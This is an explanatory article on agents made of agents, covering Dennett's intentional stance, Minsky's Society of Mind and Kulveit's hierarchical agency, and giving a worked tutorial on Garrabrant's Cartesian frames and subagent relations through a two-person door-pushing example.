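# Multi-scale agency: agents made of agents, and what counts as an individual

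## What does it mean for an agent to be made of agents?

Multi-scale agency is the study of agents that contain other agents. It draws on philosophy, mathematics, economics and biology, and covers companies, states, ant colonies, animal bodies and, on some accounts, single human minds. Each of these appears to pursue a goal and contains smaller things that also appear to pursue goals, often different ones.

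A company is a clear example of an agent made of agents. Suppose a bicycle maker cuts its prices in the spring. A rival would say that the firm wants a larger share of the market and expects lower prices to win it. Someone inside the firm would describe what each department wanted. Sales pushed for the cut because its bonus depends on the number of bicycles sold, finance resisted, and production wanted another month. A more detailed explanation would describe individual people, such as a sales manager hoping for promotion and an accountant who didn't want to reopen the budget. All three explanations of the price cut can be true.

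An agent, loosely, is a system that selects among options in a way that can be described as pursuing a goal. Theories differ in how they make this definition precise. A firm and its accountant are both agents. The accountant is a subagent, meaning an agent that is part of another agent, and the firm is the superagent that its subagents make up. The firm's price cut can be described at different levels, which differ only in how finely they divide the system. The coarser description leaves out the accountant.

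Potochnik and McGill (2012), in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, argue that the idea of universal, discrete levels of organization runs into many difficulties, and they propose the looser notion of scale instead. Firms support their argument. A pricing committee with members from sales and finance, for example, is larger than a person and smaller than the firm, but it isn't part of any department.

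By contrast, a crowd of a few hundred people in a shopping mall is arguably not a superagent, though each person in it is an agent with a goal, such as buying what's on a list or passing an hour. It is much harder to say what the crowd's goal is, and someone who already knows about the shoppers learns little from hearing that they form a crowd.

Ordinary grammar does not separate the two cases. Ribbonfarm's *Patterns of Refactored Agency* (2012) points out that a normal sentence has a place for an agent, and that collectives often fill it: Apple releases a phone, a bank forecloses on a house, a crowd storms an embassy. The sentence "The crowd went shopping" is just as grammatical.

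### Predicting a thing by its goals

A better test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we work out what the system is made of and apply the laws of physics. A cook does this roughly when judging how long a pot can stay on the burner. In the design stance, we ignore the material and assume the system will behave as it was designed to. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they would need physics to predict what it would do if it were filled with liquid helium.

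The intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The predictor first works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation. Dennett's working rule is to credit it with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The predictor then works out what it ought to desire, which for people includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. For example, you might predict that a chess computer won't take your knight because it knows that doing so would lead to the loss of a rook. Dennett also applied the strategy to clams and thermostats, and held that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way.

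That definition looks far too broad, an objection Dennett raised himself using the example of a lectern. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would stay put, and this one does. Dennett replied that we gain nothing by taking the stance here, because we already knew the lectern would stay still and made up its beliefs to fit.

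The same answer works for the mall. We can say that the crowd wants to be in the mall, but only by inferring that desire from where the crowd already is. The crowd at the embassy is different. If the police block the main gate, we can reasonably expect people to try the side gate, and we predict this by attributing to the crowd the goal of getting in. (Each rioter's own wish to get in might support the same prediction, a difficulty that proper tests for collective agency have to address.) So there may be no general answer for crowds.

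A more serious worry is that agency becomes a fact about the observer. Dennett replied that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He imagined Martians who could compute every movement on Wall Street from its particles, without using beliefs or desires. Suppose a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. The Martians predict the exact motions of the broker's fingers, but countless other motions, by this broker or someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who do not see this have missed a real pattern, so Dennett thought the brokers would still be agents, even for the Martians.

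Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made the notion of a pattern more exact by counting a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a point-by-point list, whether or not anyone ever finds it. For example, listing every dot in a picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form black bars with a few specks of noise, a rule for the bars plus a list of the exceptions takes fewer. As the noise grows, the list of exceptions gets longer, until using the rule no longer shortens the description.

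For the bicycle firm, the rule is "it wants market share" and the exceptions are the days when it does something foolish. The rule is justified if the rule and exceptions together are much shorter than a record of who said what to whom. Dennett also remarked that the presence of one pattern does not exclude the presence of another. He was discussing rival interpretations of a single person, but the remark also applies to different levels of organization. The firm can be an agent while its employees remain agents, and nobody has to decide which is the real one. The test does not explain how the firm's goal arises from the employees' goals.

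The intentional stance also doesn't specify in advance which goal to try attributing to an agent. The undated *Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that collectives of more than about a thousand people communicate too poorly to agree on complicated values, so if they cohere at all, they settle on the simplest aim, to keep existing. It supports this with only a few examples, including communist states that turned to nationalism. Still, applying the intentional stance requires this kind of claim, which would let someone predict what a large organization will do.

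### Minsky's mindless parts

The parts of a firm are people, who are clearly agents, but it is less clear whether the parts of a mind are agents. In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents, each mindless by itself. His main example came from years of trying to get machines to play with children's blocks.

In Minsky's example, a child is building a tower, and an agent called Builder is in charge. Builder calls on one agent to choose a spot, another called Add to put on a block, and a third to judge whether the tower is high enough. Add calls on Find, Get and Put, which in turn depend on agents for seeing, grasping, moving and letting go. An agent's rank is therefore relative. As Minsky notes under *Hierarchies*, Add is Builder's subordinate and Find's boss.

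In the part of the book that begins with *The World of Blocks*, Minsky's one strict rule is that no agent may itself be intelligent. A theory that broke this rule would assume the intelligence it was meant to explain, much as the nineteenth-century chess-playing "machine" relied on a person hidden inside. So whenever an agent has to do something complicated, the theorist must replace it with a group of agents that do simpler things.

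Someone watching Minsky's Builder from outside would say it knows how to build a tower, but someone looking inside would find only switches turning one another on and off. To distinguish these views, Minsky uses "agency" for any assembly of parts considered for what it can accomplish as a unit, and "agent" for a part simple enough to understand by itself (both are defined in the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*). A driver treats the steering wheel as an agency that changes the car's direction. When the steering fails, it is better to think of the wheel as an agent that turns a shaft, which turns a gear. This is close to Dennett's switching between stances, but the vocabulary can mislead, because Minsky's "agents" are deliberately too simple to be agents in the sense of pursuing goals based on beliefs.

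If every agent consists of smaller agents, the explanation never reaches the bottom, but if the smallest parts are not agents, agency has to begin at some level above them. Researchers disagree about whether there is a line where it begins. *Notes on Compositional Agency* attributes to the biologist Michael Levin the view that there is no line, because agency comes in degrees and the parts of a system each have slightly less of it than the whole. Enough small steps would reach zero, but a human body is perhaps half a dozen recognized levels above its molecules, so either some of the steps are large or there are many more levels than the textbooks list. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, would rather draw a line. The *Notes* report his suggestion that a part counts as a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds strategically to its place in the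 wider world. Grasp would not count under this definition, and presumably neither would a liver cell, but the accountant would.

### Kulveit's request for a theory

Neither Dennett's test nor Minsky's picture provides a mathematics that describes a whole and its parts together. Jan Kulveit, who leads the research group Alignment of Complex Systems, called for one in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), in a conversation with the language model Claude. He uses Dennett's definition of an agent as a working definition. Claude suggested that Dennett's intentional stance is useful for an ant colony or a corporation but not for a crowd in a mall, and Kulveit agreed with the distinction. He also admitted that he had no satisfactory account of what separates a real superagent from agents that happen to be together.

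Existing mathematics mostly describes agents by what they want. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For a firm that cared only about profit, the number could be its profit.

The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an option with a one-in-four chance of a utility of 100, and otherwise zero, has an expected utility of 25. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

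Game theory studies what happens when agents compete or cooperate. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit tells Filan that it works well for agents on the same level, such as two people or two countries. He thinks we lack an equally good theory of vertical relationships, such as the one between a country and its citizens.

Kulveit has three requirements for a theory of agents made of agents. The objects at every level must be of the same type. The theory must be expressive enough for real situations, including conflict between levels. And its objects must represent intentions, such as a corporation wanting its employees to be more loyal. Existing theories tend to meet some of these requirements and fail others. In voting theory, agents combine to produce a decision or a contract, which is not an agent and so cannot take part as one in the next round. Cartesian frames, a formalism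 by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, do use one type of object throughout, but Kulveit thinks they suit actions better than beliefs or goals.

Kulveit's hardest example is a cult. Intuitively, the members have lost some of their agency to the group. Yet when asked, they approve of what they are doing, and their current utility functions agree closely with the cult's goals, so by that measure nothing has gone wrong. To express the loss, a theory would have to represent both the group and its members, and probably the members' past as well. A group can also lose agency to its members, as when an organization's parts take so much for themselves that the whole falls apart. The superagent can also be weaker than its members. A university's Tea Appreciation Society, another of Kulveit's examples, has a little agency, but its members are surely more capable agents.

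Kulveit uses "scale-free" to mean this requirement of a single type. A scale-free theory applies in the same form at every level, and it doesn't treat a bottom level as the only one with true agents. Ngo, who also wants a scale-free theory, has pointed out that a theory can be hierarchical without being scale-free, for instance if it describes three layers that do three different things. An account of a state with voters, a parliament and a court would be an example, since it doesn't place a parliament inside each voter. Ngo prefers the word "coalitional", because coalitions divide into smaller coalitions.

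Such a theory may not be worth seeking. One reader replied to Kulveit that economics, politics and psychology have mathematics for parts of their subjects, but that understanding the whole takes a mixture of tools. Kulveit answered that his problem differs from the usual ones in those fields. He wants to specify how an agent with conflicting goals, such as an AI system trained toward several objectives, ought to change over time, and he expects a mathematical specification to hold up better as the agent becomes more intelligent. He compares the problem to understanding cooperation and conflict before game theory, when knowledge of them was scattered through military handbooks and writings on gambling, and few people would have expected equations to help. The comparison shows that mathematics can help where few people expect it to, but it is not much evidence that it will help here.

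### Three questions in one

People who discuss agents made of agents tend to mix up three questions and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

The options of an agent made of agents are combinations of its parts' options. If a firm's sales department can choose among three prices and its production department among four volumes, the firm has twelve combinations open to it, and it settles on one when both departments have chosen. Working out the combinations is routine, though it gets complicated when one department's choice limits the other's. Options also combine this way in groups that are not agents. Two strangers in a mall, one choosing among three shops and the other among four cafés, have twelve joint options as well, but nobody would say the pair has a purpose.

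Having agents as parts does not by itself make the whole an agent. Under the intentional stance, the whole counts as an agent if treating it as having beliefs and desires helps predict its behavior. Stricter criteria concern how the members coordinate, or whether the whole has coherent beliefs and preferences.

Another question is which unit counts as the individual, a single thing that is distinct from its surroundings and lasts through time. An individual need not be an agent, as Dennett's lectern shows. In the bicycle firm, the intentional stance works for the firm, its departments and its staff all at once, so it doesn't settle which of them to count. *Notes on Compositional Agency* mentions Kongō Gumi, a Japanese company that has existed for almost 1,500 years, for most of that time as a small family business. Everyone in it has been replaced many times. Counting it as one company, rather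 than a series of companies with the same name, requires a rule about what has to stay the same, and predicting what the firm will do next year, however successfully, doesn't provide that rule.

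## How can a team's choices be split into its members' choices?

The bicycle firm's twelve options came from multiplying the numbers of options its departments had, which is easy when the members and their options are already known. It is less obvious how to start with a list of what the whole can do and work out one member's share of it. Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames defines that step exactly.

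Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) observe in *Cartesian Frames* that decision theory mostly evaluates acts to find the one an agent has best reason to choose. They instead study the acts themselves. Their theory assumes that an agent can freely choose from some set of options, and it leaves out what the agent wants and how likely anything is.

One small example is enough to show the whole method. Ann and Ben are at a door, and each can push or hold back. The door opens with one push if it is light, but needs two if it is heavy. Neither can tell which it is before choosing.

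### The team's table

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple C = (A, E, ·). A is the set of options open to the agent, and E is the set of states its environment might be in, which can include the choices of other agents. The dot is a function that takes an option a and a state e and returns a world, a · e. A small frame is easiest to write as a matrix, with a row for each option, a column for each state, and the resulting world in each cell. Decision theorists often use tables like this, and mathematicians call the general structure a Chu space.

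For Ann and Ben as a team, A contains four options, E contains two states of the door, and W contains two worlds, open and shut.

| Team | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Both push | open | open |
| Only Ann pushes | open | shut |
| Only Ben pushes | open | shut |
| Neither pushes | shut | shut |

The rows show what an agent can bring about. Garrabrant (2020), in slides also titled *Cartesian Frames*, defines an agent as able to ensure a set of worlds if at least one row lies entirely inside that set. The top row contains only "open", so the team can ensure that the door opens. The bottom row contains only "shut", so the team can also ensure that the door stays shut. Garrabrant says that an agent with both powers controls the matter, so the team controls whether the door opens.

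The two middle rows are identical because the result is the same whichever of the two people pushes, so we can delete one of the rows. In general, two options are duplicates if they lead to the same world in every state of the environment, and two states are duplicates if they lead to the same world under every option. Merging all duplicates gives what Garrabrant and colleagues call the biextensional collapse of the frame. Two frames C and D are biextensionally equivalent, written C ≃ D, if their collapses are the same apart from the names of the rows and columns. The team's collapse has three rows, which we could call "two push", "one pushes" and "none push".

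Whether two rows are duplicates depends on how much detail the worlds contain. Suppose Ben has a bad shoulder, and W records who pushed as well as what the door did. Then all four rows are different. To get back to the simpler table, we take a function that maps each detailed world to a coarse one and apply it to every cell.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a snack, who can ask for chocolate or not. The available snacks may be only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate, and each possibility is a column. If the worlds record only how much the person enjoys the snack, and apples and oranges are equally enjoyable, the four columns collapse to two, one with chocolate available and one without.

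The decision theorist Leonard Savage worried that the best act in a small, manageable description might not be the best in a fuller one. For example, "only Ben pushes" looks as good as "only Ann pushes" until the description includes the shoulder.

### Ann's table

Ann's own frame has two rows, since she can push or hold back. Ben is now part of her environment, along with the door, so the frame has four columns.

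| Ann | Ben pushes, light | Ben pushes, heavy | Ben holds back, light | Ben holds back, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | open | open | open | shut |
| Hold back | open | shut | shut | shut |

Each row of Ann's table contains both "open" and "shut", so she can't ensure either outcome. The middle two columns are identical, and collapsing them leaves three states of her environment: the door will open whatever she does, her push determines whether it opens, or it will stay shut whatever she does. Ben's table is the same. So the team controls the door, but no member does alone.

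Ann's table and the team's contain the same eight entries, one for each combination of what Ann does, what Ben does and how heavy the door is. Only the arrangement differs. Garrabrant and colleagues turn this into a definition. It sorts everything that bears on the outcome into three sets: X holds the member's options, Y holds those of the rest of the team, and Z holds the states of whatever lies outside the team. A single function f takes one element from each set and returns a world in W. A frame C is a multiplicative subagent of a frame D if some choice of sets and function meets two conditions:

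- the member's frame C is equivalent to (X, Y × Z), so that the member chooses x and faces a combination of y and z;
- the team's frame D is equivalent to (X × Y, Z), so that the team chooses x and y together and faces only z.

In both frames the resulting world is f(x, y, z). Here X is Ann's pair of options, Y is Ben's and Z is the pair of door weights. Going from the team to Ann changes nothing about the world. It moves the line between agent and environment so that Ben ends up on the other side of it, and the paper calls this the externalizing definition for that reason. The word "multiplicative" refers to the way the members' options multiply to give the team's. (An additive subagent, by contrast, is the same agent with some of its options removed, as after a promise.)

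The definition uses equivalence rather than equality because collapsing a table can remove rows needed to split the team's choices. In the door example, the collapsed table has only three options, so it can't be split into two options for Ann and two for Ben. Equivalence lets us put the duplicate row back, which gives four rows, one for each combination of Ann's and Ben's choices.

In theories of voting, by contrast, the individuals and the group rank the same alternatives, and the difficulty is combining the rankings. Here Ann has two options and the team has four, none of which is one of Ann's. She can contribute to "both push" but can't do it alone. Garrabrant and colleagues think a group can be held to the same standard of rationality as a person, since each has a frame with its own options. As with the two strangers in the mall, though, having joint options does not make the group an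 agent.

Frames treat agent and environment symmetrically, so even a door can take the agent's place. Swapping the rows and columns of the team's table gives its dual, a frame in which the door has the options "light" and "heavy" and Ann and Ben are its environment. Once duplicates are removed, the door's table is the same as Ann's. The tables match because the rule for opening is a majority vote. The door opens when at least two of three conditions hold: Ann pushes, Ben pushes, and the door is light. But having a frame doesn't give the door any more goals than Dennett's lectern has.

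### Maps between frames

To compare frames that don't have the same options, we need a way to translate between them. A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g: A → B and h: F → E, that satisfy

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and every f in F.

The function g runs forward, from the options of C to those of D, while h runs backward, from the states of D's environment to those of C's. In the example of Ann and the team, they run in opposite directions because each has to add what Ben does. Adding it lets g turn Ann's choice into something the team does, and lets h turn the weight of the door into a complete state of Ann's environment.

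Suppose Ben pushes. Then g maps Ann's "push" to "both push" and her "hold back" to "only Ben pushes", while h maps "light" to "Ben pushes, light" and "heavy" to "Ben pushes, heavy". For example, if Ann holds back and the door is heavy, her table has "shut" where "hold back" meets "Ben pushes, heavy", and the team's table has "shut" where "only Ben pushes" meets "heavy". The other three cells also agree. A second morphism covers the case where Ben holds back.

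Garrabrant describes a morphism as an interface through which the agent of C can deal with the environment of D, and also as a sign that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. The second reading follows from the equation. Suppose C's agent can ensure some set of worlds S by choosing a. Every entry in row g(a) of D equals some entry in row a of C, so it is also in S. D's agent can therefore ensure S by choosing g(a). This means the team can ensure whatever Ann can. No morphism runs from the team's frame to Ann's, because the team can ensure "open" and she can't.

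Together, Ann's two morphisms into the team's frame reach all four of her columns. This makes her a subagent of the team under Garrabrant and colleagues' general definition, which requires that for every state of her environment, some morphism maps a state of the team's environment to it. A multiplicative subagent must also meet a further condition, which is easier to state with a different picture of the team.

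### The game inside the team

We can think of Ann as playing two games, one inside the other. In the inner game she plays with Ben, and the result is the team's action.

| Inner game | Ben pushes | Ben holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pushes | both push | only Ann pushes |
| Ann holds back | only Ben pushes | neither pushes |

This is itself a Cartesian frame, whose "worlds" are the team's options and whose environment is the rest of the team. In the outer game, the team's option and the door together determine the resulting world.

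If M is the inner frame and D is the team's frame, chaining them gives the frame D°(M). Ann's and Ben's choices determine the team's option, and that option and the door's weight determine the world. The agent of D°(M) is Ann, and its environment is every combination of Ben's choice and the door's weight, which gives the four-column table from before.

Under the second definition, C is a multiplicative subagent of D if C ≃ D°(M) for some frame M over the team's options in which every one of those options appears. Garrabrant and colleagues call this the currying definition, after the practice in logic and programming of giving a function its arguments one at a time. They prove that it is equivalent to the externalizing definition.

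The requirement that every team option appears in M matters when the team has options that its members' listed choices never produce. Suppose the team also has a crowbar, and breaking the door leads to a third world, "broken". Ann and Ben have both sworn off the crowbar, so the inner game still has only four results, and Ann is not a multiplicative subagent of the team that could use it. She also fails the externalizing definition, which builds the member's table and the team's from the same entries, because "broken" occurs only in the team's. She is still a subagent in the general sense. She is a member of the team that has renounced the crowbar, and that team is an additive subagent of the one that has not.

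### Dividing up a team's options

Both definitions say whether a given frame is a member of a given team. A person who has only the team's table needs a way to produce members from it, and partitions provide one. A partition divides the team's options into groups, so that each option is in exactly one group. For instance, we can divide the four options according to what Ann does:

- Ann pushes: "both push" and "only Ann pushes";
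- Ann holds back: "only Ben pushes" and "neither pushes".

The team's choice now has two stages. Something selects a group of options, and something else selects an option within that group. Ann can't settle what the team does, but she can narrow the choice to the first group by pushing.

If A is the set of the team's options and B is the partition, Garrabrant and colleagues write A/B for the set of all functions q that pick one option q(b) from every group b. A function of this kind is a complete plan for the second stage. From the team's frame (A, E, ·) we then get two frames, depending on which stage we move into the environment:

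- (B, A/B × E), where the agent selects the group;
- (A/B, B × E), where the agent has a plan for each group.

In both, group b, plan q and state e lead to the world q(b) · e.

Ann is the agent that selects the group. Her environment has eight columns, four plans times two weights, but they collapse to the same three as before: the door opens whatever she does, her push decides whether it opens, or it stays shut whatever she does. The other agent is a version of Ben that picks one option from each group. There are four ways to do this, so he has four rows.

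| Ben's plan | Ann pushes, light | Ann pushes, heavy | Ann holds back, light | Ann holds back, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always push | open | open | open | shut |
| Always hold back | open | shut | shut | shut |
| Do what Ann does | open | open | shut | shut |
| Do the opposite | open | shut | open | shut |

The original Ben had only the top two rows. This Ben can also respond to what Ann does. The procedure gave him that ability because an agent that chooses within a group must have a choice for each group. Garrabrant uses the same kind of table for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. If the person can see the weather first, the options include "take it only if it rains" and "take it only if it's sunny", as well as always taking it and never taking it.

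Like Ann, the Ben who watches her is a multiplicative subagent of the team. Their options combine in eight ways, which give each of the team's four options twice, so the extra four rows are duplicates. The team's options don't have to be divided by person. We could also put "both push" and "neither pushes" in one group and the other two options in a second group. One agent then selects the group, which decides whether Ann and Ben act alike, and another agent picks an option within it. If the door is light and acting alike means that both hold back, acting alike keeps the door shut and acting differently opens it. For Ann and Ben, pushing never keeps the door shut when holding back would open it, so neither of them has this table. By the definition, the agent that chooses between "alike" and "different" is as much a multiplicative subagent as Ann is, even though it doesn't correspond to anyone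 at the door.

A single person's choice divides in the same way. A commuter choosing among several trains and several roads could consist of one part that decides between rail and car and another that has a favourite train and a favourite road. We can't determine from the partition whether either part should be called an agent.

The reverse operation, internalizing, brings part of the environment into the agent. It starts from a partition F of the environment's states. For example, we can group the four columns of Ann's table by what Ben does. The enlarged agent chooses a group as well as one of Ann's options, which gives it the team's four options. Each state of the new environment is a plan that picks one old state from each group, so it sets the door's weight if Ben pushes and its weight if he holds back. There are four such plans. In two of them, the door's weight is the same whatever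 Ben does. In the other two, it depends on whether he pushes, as if someone behind the door were watching him and deciding whether to lean on it.

The operation guarantees that Ann is a multiplicative subagent of the enlarged agent, but the enlarged agent isn't quite the original team, because its environment has two extra columns. We can do better here by grouping Ann's columns by weight instead and moving the choice within each group into the agent. Ben then knows how heavy the door is before he acts. Together, he and Ann have eight options, and deleting the duplicates leaves only the team's original three rows.

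### Joining members into a team

Internalizing starts from one member's table. An operation called the tensor product instead combines a table for each member into a table for the team. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* illustrates it with an AI supervisor that takes over a mining robot and a drilling robot and directs both at once.

The options are easy, since the supervisor can choose any pair. If Ann's frame is C = (A, E, ·) and Ben's is D = (B, F, ⋆), the tensor product C ⊗ D has A × B as its set of options. The environment takes more work. Given Ben's choice, a state of the team's environment has to supply a state of Ann's environment, and given Ann's choice, it has to supply a state of Ben's. So it consists of two functions, h: B → E and g: A → F, and they have to agree about what happens:

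a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a) for every a in A and every b in B.

Every pair of functions that satisfies this condition is a column of the tensor product. (Such a pair is a morphism from Ann's frame to the dual of Ben's.)

This gives the right answer if the worlds are detailed enough. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* gives the example of a vote among Jack, Kate and Luke on whether to have a party. Each world is a list of the people who voted in favour. Jack and Kate each have two options and four possible environments, one for each combination of votes by the other two people. There are 16 possible functions in each direction and so 256 pairs, but only two pairs satisfy the condition. They correspond to Luke voting for the party and Luke voting against it, which are the two possible environments for Jack and Kate as a team.

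The door example has the same structure as the one with Luke, with the door in Luke's place and "light" as a vote for opening. If the worlds record who pushed and how heavy the door was, the tensor product of Ann and Ben has the two columns it should have, "light" and "heavy".

It goes wrong when the worlds are only "open" and "shut". A column of the tensor product is now a rule that says, for each of the four combinations of pushing and holding back, whether the door opens. The only constraint comes from the members' tables, which never have a state in which pushing shuts a door that would otherwise have opened. Six rules meet that constraint:

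- the door opens whatever they do;
- it opens if either pushes;
- it opens if Ann pushes;
- it opens if Ben pushes;
- it opens only if both push;
- it never opens.

"It opens if either pushes" is the light door, and "it opens only if both push" is the heavy one. The other four columns are spurious, because no such door is in the story. In one of them the door never opens, so no row is all "open". In another it always opens, so no row is all "shut". The joint agent therefore controls nothing, although the real team controls the door completely. Either of these columns alone would be enough to remove its control. In the umbrella example, Garrabrant adds a state in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, and the agent loses control of everything, including the umbrella.

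A different formula for the tensor product would not solve this problem. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes a second voting scheme, in which people vote and then a coin decides whether to count the majority or let one of the three be dictator. If the worlds record only whether the party happens, Jack's table is the same under this scheme as under plain majority rule, and so is Kate's. But all six columns are real possibilities under the coin scheme, and only two are under majority rule. No formula that takes only the two members' tables as input could give both results, because simplifying the worlds removed the information about which scheme is in force.

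Sub-tensors deal with this by letting us delete columns. A sub-tensor of C and D keeps all the pairs of options and some subset X of the columns, chosen so that we can still recover each member's own table, up to equivalence. In symbols, C ≃ (A, B × X) and D ≃ (B, A × X). Keeping only the light-door column fails because Ann's table includes a state in which the door stays shut whatever she does, and that never happens with a light door. Keeping both the light-door and heavy-door columns works and gives the team's original table. A frame C is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when D is equivalent to a sub-tensor of C and some other frame. This is the same relation as before, defined by starting from the members instead of the team.

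But of the 64 ways to keep or delete the six columns, 40 meet this condition. One keeps only "it opens if Ann pushes" and "it opens if Ben pushes". Ann's table stays the same, because sometimes her push decides whether the door opens and otherwise Ben's does. Another keeps only "it opens if either pushes" and "it never opens". In that case, unlike the first, Ann and Ben can't be sure of opening the door even if both push. So at this level of detail, their tables don't determine whether they can open the door together. To find out, we have to look at the door or describe the worlds more finely.

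Joining also requires that the members be separate. In the tensor product of the team with itself, one copy could choose "both push", which ensures that the door opens, while the other chose "neither pushes", which ensures that it stays shut. No state of the environment is compatible with both choices, so the tensor product has no columns. The same happens for any two agents where one can ensure something that the other can prevent. For example, two committees that share a member can't simply be multiplied together if the worlds record what that member does, because some of the combined options would have the same person voting both ways.

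### Teams of teams

Suppose Ann and Ben are the night crew of a warehouse, which also has a crew at the loading gate. Write X for Ann's options, Y for Ben's, V for the gate crew's and Z for everything outside the warehouse. The warehouse's frame is (X × Y × V, Z). Moving the gate crew into the environment gives the night crew's frame, (X × Y, V × Z). Moving Ben there too gives Ann's frame, (X, Y × V × Z). We can also get Ann's frame in one step by moving Ben and the gate crew together, as the rest of the warehouse, so Ann is a multiplicative subagent of the warehouse directly.

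Garrabrant and colleagues show that the multiplicative relation is transitive in general, and that it still holds if we replace any of the frames with an equivalent one. In their example, a personal assistant in a corporation's sales department is a subagent of both that department and the whole corporation, but not of the finance department.

Each of these agents, whether a person, a crew or a company, has the same kind of frame. Kulveit wanted a single type of object at every level, and frames provide one, at least for options. The chain has no fixed top or bottom. The warehouse could belong to a larger firm, and if Ann's options included pushing with her left or right hand, a partition could separate the choice of whether to push from the choice of hand.

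## Is being part of a team the same relation as being bound by a commitment?

Ann is a smaller agent than the night crew because Ben makes some of the crew's choices. An agent can also become smaller by promising not to do something. In *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant calls the smaller agent a "subagent" in both cases. A football player is a subagent of the team, and a person who has made such a promise is a subagent of their earlier self. He argues that both are special cases of one simple concept, though he grants that they may not seem to belong together.

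### Giving up the country road

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate commitment with a driver choosing a route. The seaside road has a fine view in sunshine, but she will be late if it rains. The highway is always fast but never pretty. The country road is as fast as the highway and has a nice view in any weather. Each world in her table is a number representing how much she likes that outcome.

| Driver | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
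|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If she rules out the country road, the bottom row disappears and nothing else changes. The committing definition generalizes this. It uses three sets X, Y and Z, where X is a subset of Y, and a function f that takes an element of Y and an element of Z and returns a world. C is an additive subagent of D if, for some X, Y, Z and f, C is equivalent to (X, Z) and D to (Y, Z). Both agents face the same environment, unlike Ann and the crew.

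The word "committing" suggests a deliberate promise, but here it means only deleting a row from the table. The table would be the same if the country road were flooded, or if the driver had never heard of it. (Garrabrant and colleagues first introduce it as a road she discovers.) People usually make promises for their effect on others, and deleting rows doesn't capture that effect. Suppose Ann and Ben swear off the crowbar, and the owner, reassured, stops weighing down the door. Their environment then loses its "heavy" column, and Ann can open the door alone, whereas removing rows never lets an agent ensure anything new. Garrabrant and colleagues treat removing columns as a separate operation, which they call assuming.

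### One definition for both

Ann's two morphisms made her a subagent of the crew because together they reach every state of her environment. Garrabrant calls this test the covering definition. The driver passes it with a single morphism, which sends each remaining road and each kind of weather to itself.

The inner games also differ. Ann plays hers with Ben, while the committed driver's has a single column because nobody else affects which road she takes. A subagent is additive if a single column is enough for its inner game, and multiplicative if its inner game can include every option of the larger agent. The general definition of a subagent requires neither condition.

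Garrabrant argues for treating the two as one concept partly because the definition can be so short. Let ⊥ be the frame whose agent picks a world and whose environment has only one state. A morphism from C to ⊥ corresponds to a state of C's environment, since in a given state each option leads to a definite world. C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ is a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. Roughly, this means that C's agent affects the world only through D's agent.

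A short definition is some evidence that a concept is natural, and Garrabrant proves that this one is equivalent to the covering and inner-game definitions. But it admits odd cases. The agent of ⊥, which picks the entire course of events, is a superagent of every agent, so any two strangers in a mall are subagents of it. An agent whose environment has no possible states is a subagent of every agent, because there is no state for which the condition could fail.

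### Committing first, then joining

Every subagent relation combines the two special cases. By Garrabrant and colleagues' decomposition theorem, C₀ is a subagent of C₁ exactly when C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of some C₂ that is itself an additive subagent of C₁.

In Garrabrant's example, Alice, Bob, Carol and some other children must choose whether to play baseball or football against another group. At first, their options include everything they could do in either game. When they choose football, they give up the baseball options, so the football team is an additive subagent of the original group. Alice the football player is a multiplicative subagent of the football team. She is a different agent from Alice the baseball player, who would have had different options and a different environment.

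The proof uses the same two steps. If C₀ is a subagent of C₁, there is an inner game in which C₀'s choice, perhaps together with other things, selects one of C₁'s options. Some of C₁'s options may be impossible to select in that game. Deleting them gives C₂, which is an additive subagent of C₁ by definition. Every remaining option can be selected, so C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂. The converse holds because both special cases are subagent relations and the general relation is transitive.

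The theorem also applies to promises that members make on their own. Suppose Ann promises to push. She now has one option, and the crew has lost two of its options, "only Ben pushes" and "neither pushes". Ann is a member of the crew that has only the other two options, so we can redescribe her promise as one made by the crew. Garrabrant concedes that splitting a subagent relation this way will feel less natural in some cases than it does for the football team.

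### Alice, Bob and the dessert

In one of Garrabrant's examples, Alice and Bob will have either cake or pie for dessert, and Alice is in charge. She can choose cake, choose pie, or leave the decision to Bob.

| Alice | Bob would choose cake | Bob would choose pie |
|---|---|---|
| Choose cake | cake | cake |
| Choose pie | pie | pie |
| Leave it to Bob | cake | pie |

The team chooses cake or pie, so its table has two rows and one column. Alice is a subagent of the team for the same reason that Ann is. One morphism sends "leave it to Bob" to "cake", which covers the state in which Bob would choose cake. Another covers the state in which he would choose pie.

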